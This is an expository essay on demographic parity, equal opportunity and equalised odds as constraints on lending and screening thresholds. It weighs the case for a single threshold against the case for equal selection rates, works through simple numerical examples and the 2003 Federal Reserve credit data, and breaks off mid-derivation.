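# Demographic parity and equal opportunity as constraints on score thresholds: what they cost and whom they help

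## The decision problem: one score, two groups, grant or refuse

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds restrict how an institution turns scores into yes-or-no decisions about people from different groups. Banks score loan applicants, colleges score candidates, and advertisers score how likely someone is to want a product. The institution gains when it accepts a person who goes on to succeed and loses when that person fails. If one group has lower scores overall, an institution that considers only its own return will usually accept a smaller share of that group. Each rule requires the institution to close some gap between the groups, which lowers its return.

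Lending is the usual example. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) sets out a version of the problem that later papers have adapted. Group A is the disadvantaged group, with generally lower scores, and group B is the advantaged one. Each applicant has a single numerical score x, and the bank either grants the loan or refuses it. The bank cannot charge a higher interest rate for a middling score, although real lenders do. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) found that interest rates fall steadily as scores rise. The model leaves out interest rates because the fairness rules require a yes-or-no decision.

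### Scores, cut-offs and the break-even point

A group's score distribution π(x) gives the share of its members at each score. The success probability p(x) is the chance that an applicant with score x repays, which rises with x. In the basic model, p(x) is the same function for both groups, and the groups differ only in their score distributions. Summing π(x)p(x) over all scores gives a group's base rate, the share of its members who would repay if accepted.

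A policy τ(x) is the probability that the bank accepts an applicant with score x. Under a threshold policy, the bank picks a cut-off c, accepts everyone above it, refuses everyone below it, and accepts those exactly at c with some probability γ. The lottery is needed because scores come in steps. Suppose 20% of a group scores above the cut-off and 30% exactly at it. To accept 35% of the group, the bank has to accept half of those at the cut-off, so γ is 0.5. Every acceptance share from 0 to 100% corresponds to one threshold policy, so we can describe the policy either by that share or by c and γ. Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the bank loses nothing by using only threshold policies.

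Where should the cut-off go? Let the bank earn u₊ on a repaid loan and u₋, a negative number, on a default. Its expected return on an applicant with score x is

u(x) = u₊ p(x) + u₋ (1 − p(x)).

Setting this to zero and solving for p(x) gives the bank's break-even point:

p* = −u₋ / (u₊ − u₋).

For a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the break-even repayment probability p* is 4/5, or 0.8. Of five borrowers at that point, four repay and earn the bank 4 in total, and the fifth defaults and loses it 4. If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, p* rises to 10/11, about 0.91. The formula does not depend on the score distributions, so as long as p(x) is the same for both groups, an unconstrained bank has no reason to treat them differently. It uses one cut-off for everyone, which is called the single-threshold policy.

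We can also assign a cost to refusing good borrowers. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) allows a separate cost for each combination of decision and outcome. If refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, lending to someone who defaults costs 4, and correct decisions cost nothing, the break-even point is again 0.8. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds, used 0.82. That figure came from a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, which corresponded to a default rate of 18%.

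### What one cut-off does to two groups

Three rates describe how a policy treats a group. Sums run over all scores.

- The selection rate is the share of the group that the bank accepts: SR = Σ π(x)τ(x).
- The true positive rate is the share it accepts among those who would succeed: TPR = Σ π(x)p(x)τ(x) / Σ π(x)p(x).
- The false positive rate is the share it accepts among those who would fail: FPR = Σ π(x)(1 − p(x))τ(x) / Σ π(x)(1 − p(x)).

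The last two rates count people the bank refuses, and a bank seldom learns whether those people would have repaid, so it has to estimate these rates from p(x).

A made-up example shows how the rates can differ. Each group has 100 applicants, and there are three possible scores, with success probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 in both groups. The bank breaks even at a success probability of 0.8, so it accepts only applicants with the top score.

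| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with p = 0.4 | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants with p = 0.7 | 30 | 30 |
| Applicants with p = 0.9 | 20 | 50 |
| Base rate | 59% | 74% |
| Selection rate | 20% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 31% | 61% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 19% |

The selection rates differ because a larger share of group B scores above the threshold. The true positive rates differ because good borrowers in group A are less likely to have the top score: 18 of the 59 people in group A who would repay have it, compared with 45 of 74 in group B. The other 41 in group A would also repay, but the bank refuses them because too many applicants with the same scores would not, and it cannot tell them apart. A good borrower in group A is therefore about half as likely to get a loan as one in group B, even though the score is equally accurate for both groups and the bank applies the same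 standard.

The gap in true positive rates usually runs in this direction, but it can reverse. Suppose group A has 70 applicants with a score of 0.4 and 30 with 0.9, while group B has 60 with 0.7 and 40 with 0.9. The bank now accepts 30% of A and 40% of B, yet it accepts 49% of A's good borrowers and only 46% of B's. Group A's scores are sharply divided, which makes its good borrowers easier to identify. Liu and colleagues trace the effect to this kind of inequality within the disadvantaged group.

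### The three constraints

To get the bank's total utility, one averages its expected return over all the applicants in each group, counting zero for anyone it refuses, and weights the two averages by the size of the groups:

U = g(A) Σ π(x)τ(x)u(x) for group A + g(B) Σ π(x)τ(x)u(x) for group B,

where g(A) and g(B) are the groups' shares of the population. Under a fairness constraint the bank still makes U as large as it can, but only among the policies that satisfy the constraint.

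- Demographic parity: SR(A) = SR(B). The bank must accept the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: TPR(A) = TPR(B). Among people who would repay, the bank must accept the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds: TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B). The bank must do the same among people who would repay and also among people who would default.

The bank cannot meet any of these constraints with a single cut-off, except by luck. It needs a separate cut-off for each group, and its choice depends on the weights g(A) and g(B). If group A is small, moving A's cut-off a long way costs the bank less than moving B's a little, so the bank mostly adjusts A's. Equalised odds requires two rates to match across the groups, which one cut-off per group generally cannot achieve, so Hardt and colleagues have the bank use a lottery to assign applicants within a group to one of two cut-offs.

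Could an institution satisfy all three? The selection rate is tied to the other two rates by an identity:

SR = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). That product is zero only when the base rates are equal, or when TPR equals FPR, meaning the bank is as likely to lend to a future defaulter as to a good borrower. Otherwise, the bank has to choose between demographic parity and equalized odds (equal TPR and FPR across groups). *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) works through this conflict with mortgage applicants.

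### What could count as welfare

None of the constraints depends on what a loan does to the borrower, so a claim that one of them helps group A needs a separate measure of benefit. The simplest measure counts acceptance itself as the benefit. Valdrighi and colleagues express this as the harm of being refused. If every refusal harms an applicant equally, equalising the average harm across groups amounts to demographic parity. If refusal harms only applicants who would have repaid, equalising the average gives a variant of equal opportunity, in which the average is taken over the whole group instead of only those who would have repaid. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on whom one thinks a refusal harms.

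But a loan can also hurt the person who gets it. Liu and colleagues measure welfare by the later change in the applicant's credit score, which rises by c₊ after repayment and changes by c₋, a negative number, after default. The expected change, Δ(x) = c₊ p(x) + c₋ (1 − p(x)), has the same form as the bank's return, so the applicant also has a break-even point, which may differ from the bank's. The average of these changes over a group is the change in the group's mean score, and the outcome curve plots this average against the selection rate. In the model, people the bank refuses keep their score. A refused application may actually lower a score slightly, and a small change to the model can account for this.

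Most of the mathematics still works if Δ(x) stands for a change in some broader measure of well-being, but such a measure is hard to find. Credit files record payments and debts, and the Federal Reserve had no direct record of people's wealth or employment to supplement them. Using a mean also hides differences within a group, since a policy can raise the group's average score while leaving some of its members in serious difficulty.

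### The credit data from 2003

Much of the empirical work on these questions uses one set of American credit scores. They come from a study of credit scoring that Congress requested in a 2003 law and the Federal Reserve published in August 2007. TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies, supplied the credit records of a nationally representative sample of 301,536 people as of 30 June 2003, and Federal Reserve staff matched them to Social Security files to learn each person's race. Federal law generally forbids lenders to collect data on race in applications for credit other than mortgages, which partly explains why researchers keep using this sample.

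The data cover 301,536 people, but the Federal Reserve reports that about a fifth of them had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. Its main comparisons use the 232,467 people who had both a TransRisk score and a second commercial score. Papers on fairness commonly describe the data as 301,536 TransRisk scores, which overstates the number of scores. They also often call them FICO scores, although TransRisk is TransUnion's own product, distinct from FICO's. Some of the racial categories are estimates, because before 1981 the Social Security form offered only "white", "black" and "other", and the staff used a statistical model to work out which earlier applicants were Hispanic, Asian or Native American. This matters less for comparisons of Black and white borrowers, which are the ones most papers make.

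Researchers work with group-level summaries rather than individual records. According to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), the public file contains the number of people in each racial group, the cumulative distribution of their scores, and the percentage with a "bad" outcome in each score bin. This is enough for the model because it provides π(x) and p(x) for each group.

TransRisk scores differ greatly between groups. When the Federal Reserve ranked everyone from 0 to 100, with 50 as the median, the mean rank was 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people and 25.6 for Black people. Based on the Federal Reserve's breakdown by tenths of the ranking, a single cut-off at the national median would accept 55% of the white group and 15% of the Black group.

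"Bad" here covers anyone who, in the 18 months to the end of 2004, fell at least 90 days behind on any account or had a comparably serious problem, such as a bankruptcy or a new debt in collection. By that measure, 28% of all people and 65.9% of Black people turned out bad. This is a poor proxy for default on the particular loan a bank is considering. Hardt and colleagues note that the 18% default rate at a score of 620 corresponds to a chance of only about 2% on an individual new loan. They used the broad measure anyway because it brings out the contrast between the constraints. The thresholds and profits in papers that use these data therefore illustrate the theory, and a bank could not take its cut-off from them.

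A score also doesn't mean quite the same thing for everyone in the sample. At the same TransRisk scores, Black people had a bad outcome 5.6 percentage points more often than the whole population. Liu and colleagues therefore let p(x) differ by race in their simulations, and suggest that the score may mismeasure one group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points to social circumstances that the score does not fully capture.

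The data are also old. The scores date from more than 23 years ago, and the repayment record stops before the 2008 financial crisis. Papers from 2026 still use these data, including the one Valdrighi and colleagues published in November. The Federal Reserve cautioned that its results for 2003 and 2004 might not hold for another period, because credit use and the economy change.

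## The case for one threshold for everyone

Under a single threshold, two applicants with the same chance of repaying get the same decision, whatever their group. Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their co-authors hold that this is what equal treatment means. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend that institutions "treat similarly risky people similarly", using the most accurate risk estimates they can produce. An institution that departs from this rule rejects some applicants who are more likely to repay than others it accepts.

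The made-up example in the previous section shows the effect of using different thresholds for the two groups. With one threshold, the bank lends to 20 people in group A and 50 in group B, all of whom have a 0.9 chance of repaying. Suppose it must still make 70 loans but accept 35% of each group. It then has to refuse 15 people in group B with a 0.9 chance of repaying and lend to 15 in group A with a 0.7 chance. Expected defaults rise from 7 to 10. With a gain of 1 per repaid loan and a loss of 4 per default, the expected return falls from 35 to 20. The bank refuses the 15 people in group B only because of their group membership, and their loans go to people less likely to repay.

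In 1957 Gary Becker described "taste-based" discrimination, in which a decision-maker holds groups to different standards and gives up profit to avoid dealing with certain people. He included ignorance as well as prejudice, so the test is whether the decision-maker gives up profit, whatever the motive. A lender with one cut-off at its break-even point passes this test if its risk estimates are right. There is also a legal argument for a single cut-off. American courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to government cut-offs that differ by race. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), a method for setting cut-offs when capacity is limited, keeps a single one to comply with discrimination law.

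### The 2017 theorem

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the best policy with and without fairness constraints. They studied judges who must detain or release defendants awaiting trial. Let r(x) be the chance that a defendant with characteristics x would commit a violent crime if released, and d(x) the probability that the judge detains that defendant. Detaining someone costs c, measured in violent crimes prevented. The utility of a policy is then the average over all defendants of

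d(x) (r(x) − c).

The bank's problem has the same form if we replace "detain" with "refuse" and "commit a violent crime" with "default". The risk r(x) becomes 1 − p(x), and c becomes 1 − p*. One of the constraints that Corbett-Davies and colleagues study is equal false positive rates, where a false positive is a harmless defendant whom the judge detains. The counterpart in lending is a good borrower whom the bank refuses, so this constraint corresponds to equal opportunity as defined here.

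The theorem assumes that risk varies continuously from 0 to 1 in every group, which removes the need for lotteries at the cut-off. It has three parts:

- With no constraint, the best policy is one cut-off for everyone, at the break-even point.
- Under demographic parity, the best policy has a separate cut-off for each group.
- Under equal opportunity, the best policy also has a separate cut-off for each group, generally at different levels from those under demographic parity.

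Without a fairness constraint, the break-even argument from the previous section applies to every group. The bank gains by accepting anyone above p* and loses by accepting anyone below it.

Demographic parity requires the bank to accept the same share s of each group. Whatever s is, the bank does best by accepting the highest-scoring applicants in each group, which gives each group its own cut-off. As s rises, each additional borrower is a worse risk than the one before, so the bank's return has a single peak. At the s that maximizes the return, the gain from lending slightly more in one group equals the loss from doing so in the other. The average of the two cut-offs, expressed as success probabilities and weighted by group size, is therefore the break-even point p*. Unless the two cut-offs are equal, one group faces a cut-off above p* and the other faces one below it.

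The argument is harder for equal opportunity, because the bank must hold fixed the share of good borrowers it accepts, not the share of all applicants. A policy might meet this constraint while lending to some people in group A with a 0.6 chance of repaying and refusing others in that group with a 0.9 chance. The bank could replace 90 of the weaker applicants, of whom 54 would repay and 36 would default, with 60 of the stronger ones, of whom 54 would repay and 6 would default. The true positive rate stays the same, so the constraint still holds, and the bank avoids 30 defaults. Such a swap is possible whenever a policy refuses safer applicants in a group while accepting riskier ones, so only a threshold policy can be the best one.

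The result still holds if the rates need only be close to each other, or if the institution has a fixed number of places to fill. It establishes that the constraints have a downside. In the 2017 paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that the two constraints discussed here would increase violent crime by released defendants in Broward County, Florida, by 7% to 9%. Whether the benefits of the constraints justify the downside is a separate question, and the researchers wrote that the best course in any given situation is unclear.

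### Infra-marginality

Defenders of a single threshold argue that a lender that accepts 50% of one group and 20% of another may still hold both to the same standard, though many people will suspect otherwise. An institution's standard is visible only among applicants who barely pass or barely fail. Selection rates and error rates average over everyone above or below the threshold, including people far from it. When two groups have different score distributions, these rates will usually differ even if the institution treats marginal applicants identically. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

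The problem first drew attention in research on human decisions. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) illustrates it with police searches. In its example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, so their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. Under a common test, the lower success rate would count as a sign that officers search Black drivers on weaker grounds, even though they apply the same 10% threshold to everyone.

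The rates can even suggest discrimination against the wrong group. In another hypothetical case from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures are consistent with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would discriminate against red drivers, but they are equally consistent with thresholds of 30% and 25%, which would discriminate against blue drivers. Which is true depends on how widely risk varies among the blue drivers, and the rates don't measure that.

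*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose base rates of success are 50% and 30%. The score is calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same probability of success in both groups. With one cut-off at a probability of 0.5, the false positive rate is 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second. The institution rejects 28.2% of the people who would have succeeded in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.3 brings both of its rates close to those of the first, but the institution would then accept someone from the second group with a 31% chance of success and reject someone from the first with a 49% chance.

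A single threshold can satisfy these constraints only in exceptional cases. In the 2023 journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, no utility-maximising policy satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. "Almost every" is used in its technical sense. Exceptions exist, but they require the distributions to line up exactly, and a small change in either one is enough to break the match.

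A gap in error rates can also shrink without anyone being treated more fairly. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging people with minor drug offences, mostly Black people who pose little risk of violence and whom judges release before trial. The number of harmless Black defendants grows but no more of them are jailed, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls, even though the new policy has arguably hurt Black people. They also closed the gap in the Broward County data by degrading the risk scores for Black defendants until the scores were barely better than random.

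Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recounts a thought experiment by Brian Hedden in which an algorithm scores people in two rooms by their exact chance of being dangerous and applies one threshold to everyone. The error rates in the two rooms will often differ, but it is hard to say who has been wronged. The example shows that unequal error rates do not by themselves make a procedure unfair. It has less force for race, because the risks in Hedden's example do not result from how society has treated the people in each room as a group.

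### Diabetes screening

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the constraints can hurt both groups, as well as cost the institution money. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with screening for type 2 diabetes. A blood test takes time and money, and an early diagnosis makes the disease easier to manage. Earlier medical research suggested that people benefit from the test if their risk is above 1.5%. That is the break-even point if catching a case early is worth about 67 times the cost of a test.

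The researchers estimated risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity, using survey data from 2011 to 2018 on 18,000 American adults. A single cut-off of 1.5% would screen about 85% of them: 76% of white people, 88% of Black people, 90% of Hispanic people and 93% of Asian people.

To equalise these rates without changing the total, a clinic could screen the riskiest 85% of each group. The cut-off would fall to about 1% for white people and rise to about 2.5% for Asian people. White people with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would then be given a test whose average benefit to them is less than its cost, while Asian people with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss a test they could expect to benefit from. Among 1,000 Asian people with a 2% risk, about 20 have diabetes. Finding those 20 early is worth the cost of about 1,340 tests and takes only 1,000.

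Equal opportunity has a similar effect. Here it requires the clinic to screen the same share of people with diabetes in each group. With the single cut-off, the clinic misses 1.7% of white people with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian people with diabetes. Lowering the cut-off to 0.9% for white people and raising it to 2.5% for Asian people brings both figures to 0.7%. The clinic then misses fewer white people with diabetes, but only by doing extra tests that are not worthwhile on average, and it misses at least seven times as many Asian people with diabetes as before.

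This example supports a single threshold well because the clinic and the patient want the same thing. No one has to give up a test so someone else can have one, and the 1.5% cut-off already reflects the harms and benefits to the patient. Lending is different because the bank chooses its cut-off for its own return. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the cut-off that is best overall may also be best for each community, since a borrower gains from a loan and also bears much of the cost of default. But the applicant's break-even point may be lower than the bank's cut-off. If it is, some people in group A just below the cut-off would benefit from a loan, and lowering the cut-off for their group would help them. The claim that both groups lose then fails, although the people in group B who lose their loans are still worse off.

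### Objections

One objection is that the policy is only as fair as the score. The theorem applies to true probabilities, but an institution has only estimates. If the estimates are off by different amounts for different groups, the same cut-off on the score corresponds to different levels of true risk. In the diabetes example, a model that omits race underestimates the risk of Asian patients and overestimates that of white patients. According to the journal version, a 1.5% cut-off on that model's score is equivalent to a true cut-off of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Those are close to the cut-offs that equal screening rates would require, and they do the same kind of harm.

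To hold everyone to the same standard, the clinic would have to put race into the model or use different cut-offs on the score. Likewise, in the 2003 credit data, a given score meant a somewhat higher risk for Black people, so a lender who wanted a single standard of risk would have to require a higher score from Black applicants, assuming the recorded outcomes were accurate and relevant to the loan.

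A lender can discriminate even with a calibrated score. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that predicts default from an applicant's ZIP code and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white people in the same ZIP code default equally often, the score is calibrated. The bank can still use it to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including creditworthy ones, if they live in areas with high default rates. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel propose improving the score with better data, and they regard wrongly recorded outcomes as perhaps the most serious obstacle to doing so. This is a fair reply to people who would use the constraints to repair a bad score, since equalising rates doesn't correct the score. It also means that a single threshold has little claim to fairness until someone has checked what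 the score measures and leaves out.

Another objection is that even if the score is accurate, the groups may differ because of past discrimination. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) observes that comparing only people of similar estimated merit assumes a level playing field. If past discrimination lowered group A's incomes, a lender who applies the same standard to everyone passes on its effects. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that such differences come from past social and economic discrimination, but deny that this makes the estimates of present risk inaccurate, or that adjusting them to equalise error rates would lead to better policy. They allow that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. So the disagreement is partly about whether a lender should help to correct an injustice it may not have caused, and partly about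 whether these constraints would correct it.

Whether people think a gap between groups is fair seems to depend on its cause. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 participants to rate hypothetical systems for predicting cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred a system that was equally accurate for both groups when models trained separately on each group were equally accurate, or when they had no information about those models' accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer to preserve the difference, but they were less accepting of it if they attributed it to biased or unbalanced data. The study is weak evidence about lending because it asked about accuracy, not about who gets a loan, and it recruited through engineering mailing lists, student dormitories and data-science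 groups.

The last objection is that the argument judges decisions by the institution's utility. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a bank's best cut-off may not be society's, but they answer that a threshold policy is still best once policymakers have decided how to weigh private against public benefits. That answer supports moving the cut-off, for example by lowering it for everyone. It supports a single cut-off only if a loan or a refusal matters equally whoever receives it, and if one person's outcome doesn't affect the value of another's. A college that values a diverse class doesn't meet the second condition, because the value of admitting one applicant depends on who else is admitted.

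To test how much people care about distribution when help is scarce, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how to spend $10,000 on free rides to court in an imagined city. The city has 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents with court dates, and Black residents' rides cost more because they live farther away on average. Spending the money wherever it buys the most appearances, the counterpart of a single threshold, gets 730 more people to court and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. An even split gets 710 more people to court. The even split was the most popular choice, and only 19% chose the option with the most appearances, even though missing a court date can lead to jail.

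The journal version builds such preferences into the utility. A college with limited places might value an applicant's chance of graduating, plus a bonus λ if the applicant belongs to a group it wants to admit more of. For any λ above zero, the best policy has a lower cut-off for that group. The researchers therefore do not defend one threshold for every decision. They object to demographic parity and equal error rates because a formula sets the gap between the cut-offs, when the college should choose it by deciding how much diversity is worth. They accept that a policy satisfying demographic parity can be efficient in this setting, but it is the college's best choice only for a particular value of λ.

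## The case for equal selection rates

The case for demographic parity is based on the benefits of being selected, while the case for a single threshold is based on the bank's aim of finding people who will repay. A loan can pay for a house or a business, and a job or a college place can affect someone's income for decades. If access to these things matters in itself, a group with a 20% selection rate is missing out when another has 50%, even if the bank applied the same threshold to both.

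*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) gives an example in which this argument is persuasive. A flood hits a city and its suburbs, and a computer model determines where rescue drones go. Most of the orange group lives in the city and most of the green group in the suburbs. A drone is more likely to save someone in the crowded city, so a model that maximises lives saved sends most of the drones there. An orange person then has perhaps ten times a green person's chance of rescue. Everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody deserves a lower chance of it for living in a suburb. Hertweck and her co-authors conclude that fairness calls for equal chances, though they would accept a compromise that gives some weight to the total number of lives saved.

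The flood example depends on rescue being good for everyone who gets it, not on any past injustice to the green group. Advertising is similar. In the 1980s, companies aimed computer advertisements at men more than women, which Liu and colleagues say arguably contributed to today's gender gap in computing. Seeing an advertisement does a person almost no harm, so there is little reason not to show it equally to men and women. Loans are a harder case because they can hurt borrowers who default.

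### Equal groups with unequal scores

Another defence of parity depends on what a gap in scores means. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities an institution wants to judge from the measurements it has. A college may want determined students, but it sees only grades, test scores and perhaps survey answers. One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements closely reflect those qualities. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups barely differ in the underlying qualities, so a large gap in scores must come from the way the institution measures them.

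*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, a 2018 paper that builds on this distinction, uses arrest records as an example. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same crimes, a model trained on arrests will probably rate that group as more likely to reoffend, even if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

If the groups are equal in true quality, the argument for parity is short. Friedler and her co-authors measure the distance between two groups as the average change to one group's members needed to make its distribution match the other's. Suppose the groups are at most ε apart in true quality, and parity keeps them at most ε′ apart in the decisions they receive. Then the distance between them can't change by more than the larger of ε and ε′ between true quality and decision. The proof makes no assumption about the scores, so it holds however distorted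 they are.

For example, suppose the two groups are equally creditworthy, but every score in group A is 40 points too low. With a single cut-off, the bank refuses people in group A who are just as creditworthy as people it accepts in group B. If the bank instead accepts the top 35% of each group, the people it accepts are equally creditworthy in both groups, and it doesn't need to know the size of the error. But if the error varies from person to person within group A, parity still gives the group the right number of loans, but some of them go to the wrong people.

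If the groups really differ and the scores exaggerate the difference, parity overcorrects. As Friedler and colleagues point out, people in the stronger group then get worse decisions than less able people in the other group. In the 2003 credit data, Black people had bad outcomes more than twice as often as the population as a whole, and errors in the records would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

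But "we're all equal" can also express a decision to treat groups as equal even if they differ now for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of local schools. Hertweck and her co-authors illustrate the two readings with a lending example from Reuben Binns, in which women's credit records show less repayment than men's. If lenders gave men more time to pay, the records are misleading. If women repay less because they are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder, the records are accurate but the disadvantage may be unjust. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns argues that the important disagreement is about assumptions like these, not about whether to be fair to individuals or to groups.

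Hertweck and her co-authors use the term "life's bias" for whatever turns equal potential at birth into unequal ability later. Some of it may not be unjust. On one view, parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and leads to unequal test scores. So whether such a gap calls for demographic parity depends partly on one's theory of justice.

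They then test a natural rule: use parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either bad measurement or injustice caused the gap. The flood example supports parity, although neither cause is present. For the opposite case, they imagine that discrimination has forced more green mothers to live near polluting factories, so their babies more often have a painful, life-shortening disorder. A treatment during pregnancy cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly which babies need it. To treat equal shares of both groups, doctors would have to treat healthy babies or leave sick ones untreated. That would harm some children and help none, even though the difference between the groups is unjust.

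The two examples differ in who benefits. Everyone in the flood wants to be rescued, but only families whose babies have the disorder want the treatment. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that judging whether parity is fair requires looking at how the decisions affect people, as well as at what caused the gap. Past injustice therefore supports parity in lending only to the extent that the additional borrowers want the loans and benefit from them.

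### What outcome records leave out

Equal opportunity compares people who would succeed, so an institution needs outcome records to apply it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, object to treating those records as neutral. They call a fairness rule "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly reproduced the recorded outcomes would always satisfy it. Equal opportunity and equalised odds fit this definition, as do most of the 20 rules in a 2018 survey. Demographic parity does not, because such a model violates it whenever the groups' recorded success rates differ.

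Their main example comes from England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented A-level exams. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that based pupils' grades partly on their school's past results. Strong pupils at weaker schools got lower grades than they deserved, which disproportionately affected poorer and ethnic-minority pupils. After a public outcry, officials raised the grades to match teachers' predictions. This stopped schools' past results from lowering strong pupils' grades but did not address the unequal schooling behind those results.

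The argument works better for some records than for others. If a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, the records include its managers' prejudices. Even a record of who passed probation may reflect a hostile workplace. Loan repayment is more objective, although past injustice may affect a borrower's chance of repaying. Wachter and her co-authors themselves warn that lenders who apply parity blindly could lend to people who can't repay, causing more bankruptcies in the disadvantaged group.

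Outcome records also leave out the people the institution refused. To measure its true positive rates directly, a bank would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it normally refuses and see who repaid. Wachter and colleagues think banks are very unlikely to do this regularly. Demographic parity is much easier to check, because a regulator needs only each applicant's group and the bank's decision, and doesn't have to wait months to see who repays.

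This advantage applies only to checking the rule. To choose thresholds that satisfy parity at the lowest cost, a bank still needs to estimate repayment probabilities. An equal selection rate among applicants can also be misleading if the bank discourages most of group A from applying.

### How the bank sets the thresholds

Since the bank takes the top scorers in each group, it only has to choose the common selection rate β. Let QA(β) be the lowest score it accepts from group A, and QB(β) the lowest score it accepts from group B.

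Now suppose the bank raises β slightly. It accepts a few more people with score QA and a few more with score QB, in proportion to the sizes of the groups. For each unit of increase in β, its return changes by

g(A) u(QA) + g(B) u(QB).

Both marginal scores fall as β rises, so this sum falls too. The bank should continue while the sum is positive and stop when it reaches zero:

g(A) u(QA) + g(B) u(QB) = 0.

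Because scores come in steps, the sum may jump from positive to negative without equalling zero, in which case the bank stops at the jump. Liu and colleagues prove both versions.

The made-up groups from the first section show how the condition works. With the same gain of 1 and loss of 4, the bank expects to earn 0.5 on an applicant with a 0.9 chance of repaying, lose 0.5 on one with a 0.7 chance, and lose 2 on one with a 0.4 chance.

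| Common selection rate | Return on marginal applicant in A | Return on marginal applicant in B | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 20% to 50% | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 × (g(B) − g(A)) |
| 50% to 80% | −2 | −0.5 | negative |
| 80% to 100% | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With a single threshold, the bank accepts 20% of group A and 50% of group B. Under parity, the rate it chooses for both groups depends on which group is larger. If group A is smaller, raising the common rate increases the bank's total return up to 50%, so the bank raises A's rate to match B's. If group A is larger, raising the common rate above 20% reduces the total return, so the bank cuts B's rate to match A's. If the groups are the same size, every common rate from 20% to 50% gives the same return.

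The reason is that raising group A's rate costs the bank less than cutting group B's. Liu and her co-authors assume in their simulations that 18% of applicants are Black and 82% are white. If group A likewise makes up 18 of 100 applicants here, raising its rate from 20% to 50% would cost the bank 2.7, while cutting group B's rate from 50% to 20% would cost 12.3.

With many possible scores, the common rate changes more gradually as the groups' sizes change. Take any rate β at which the marginal applicant is unprofitable in group A and profitable in group B. The bank goes beyond β if

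g(A) < u(QB) / (u(QB) − u(QA)).

As group A gets smaller, its selection rate under parity therefore approaches the rate group B had under a single threshold. The common rate always lies between the two groups' single-threshold rates, because the lender would profit from approving more applicants in both groups at any rate below that range, and fewer at any rate above it. So if group A starts with the lower rate, parity never reduces it. The additional loans may not help the group, though, and they can do harm if the rate rises too far.

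The case for parity weakens when group A is large. If group A makes up 60 of 100 applicants in the example, the bank meets the constraint by refusing 12 people in group B who each have a 0.9 chance of repaying, and nobody in group A gets an additional loan. A defender of parity who cares about access for group A has little reason to welcome this. The problem doesn't arise when an institution has a fixed number of places to fill, because every place that group B loses then goes to group A.

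### Penalties and the 80% rule

A regulator could also tolerate a small gap, or charge the bank for it. Suppose the bank pays a penalty proportional to the difference in selection rates, and so maximises

U − λ |SR(A) − SR(B)|.

While group A's rate is the lower, accepting one more person from A narrows the gap, and accepting one more from B widens it. The bank therefore sets its two cut-offs where

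u(QA) = −λ / g(A) and u(QB) = λ / g(B).

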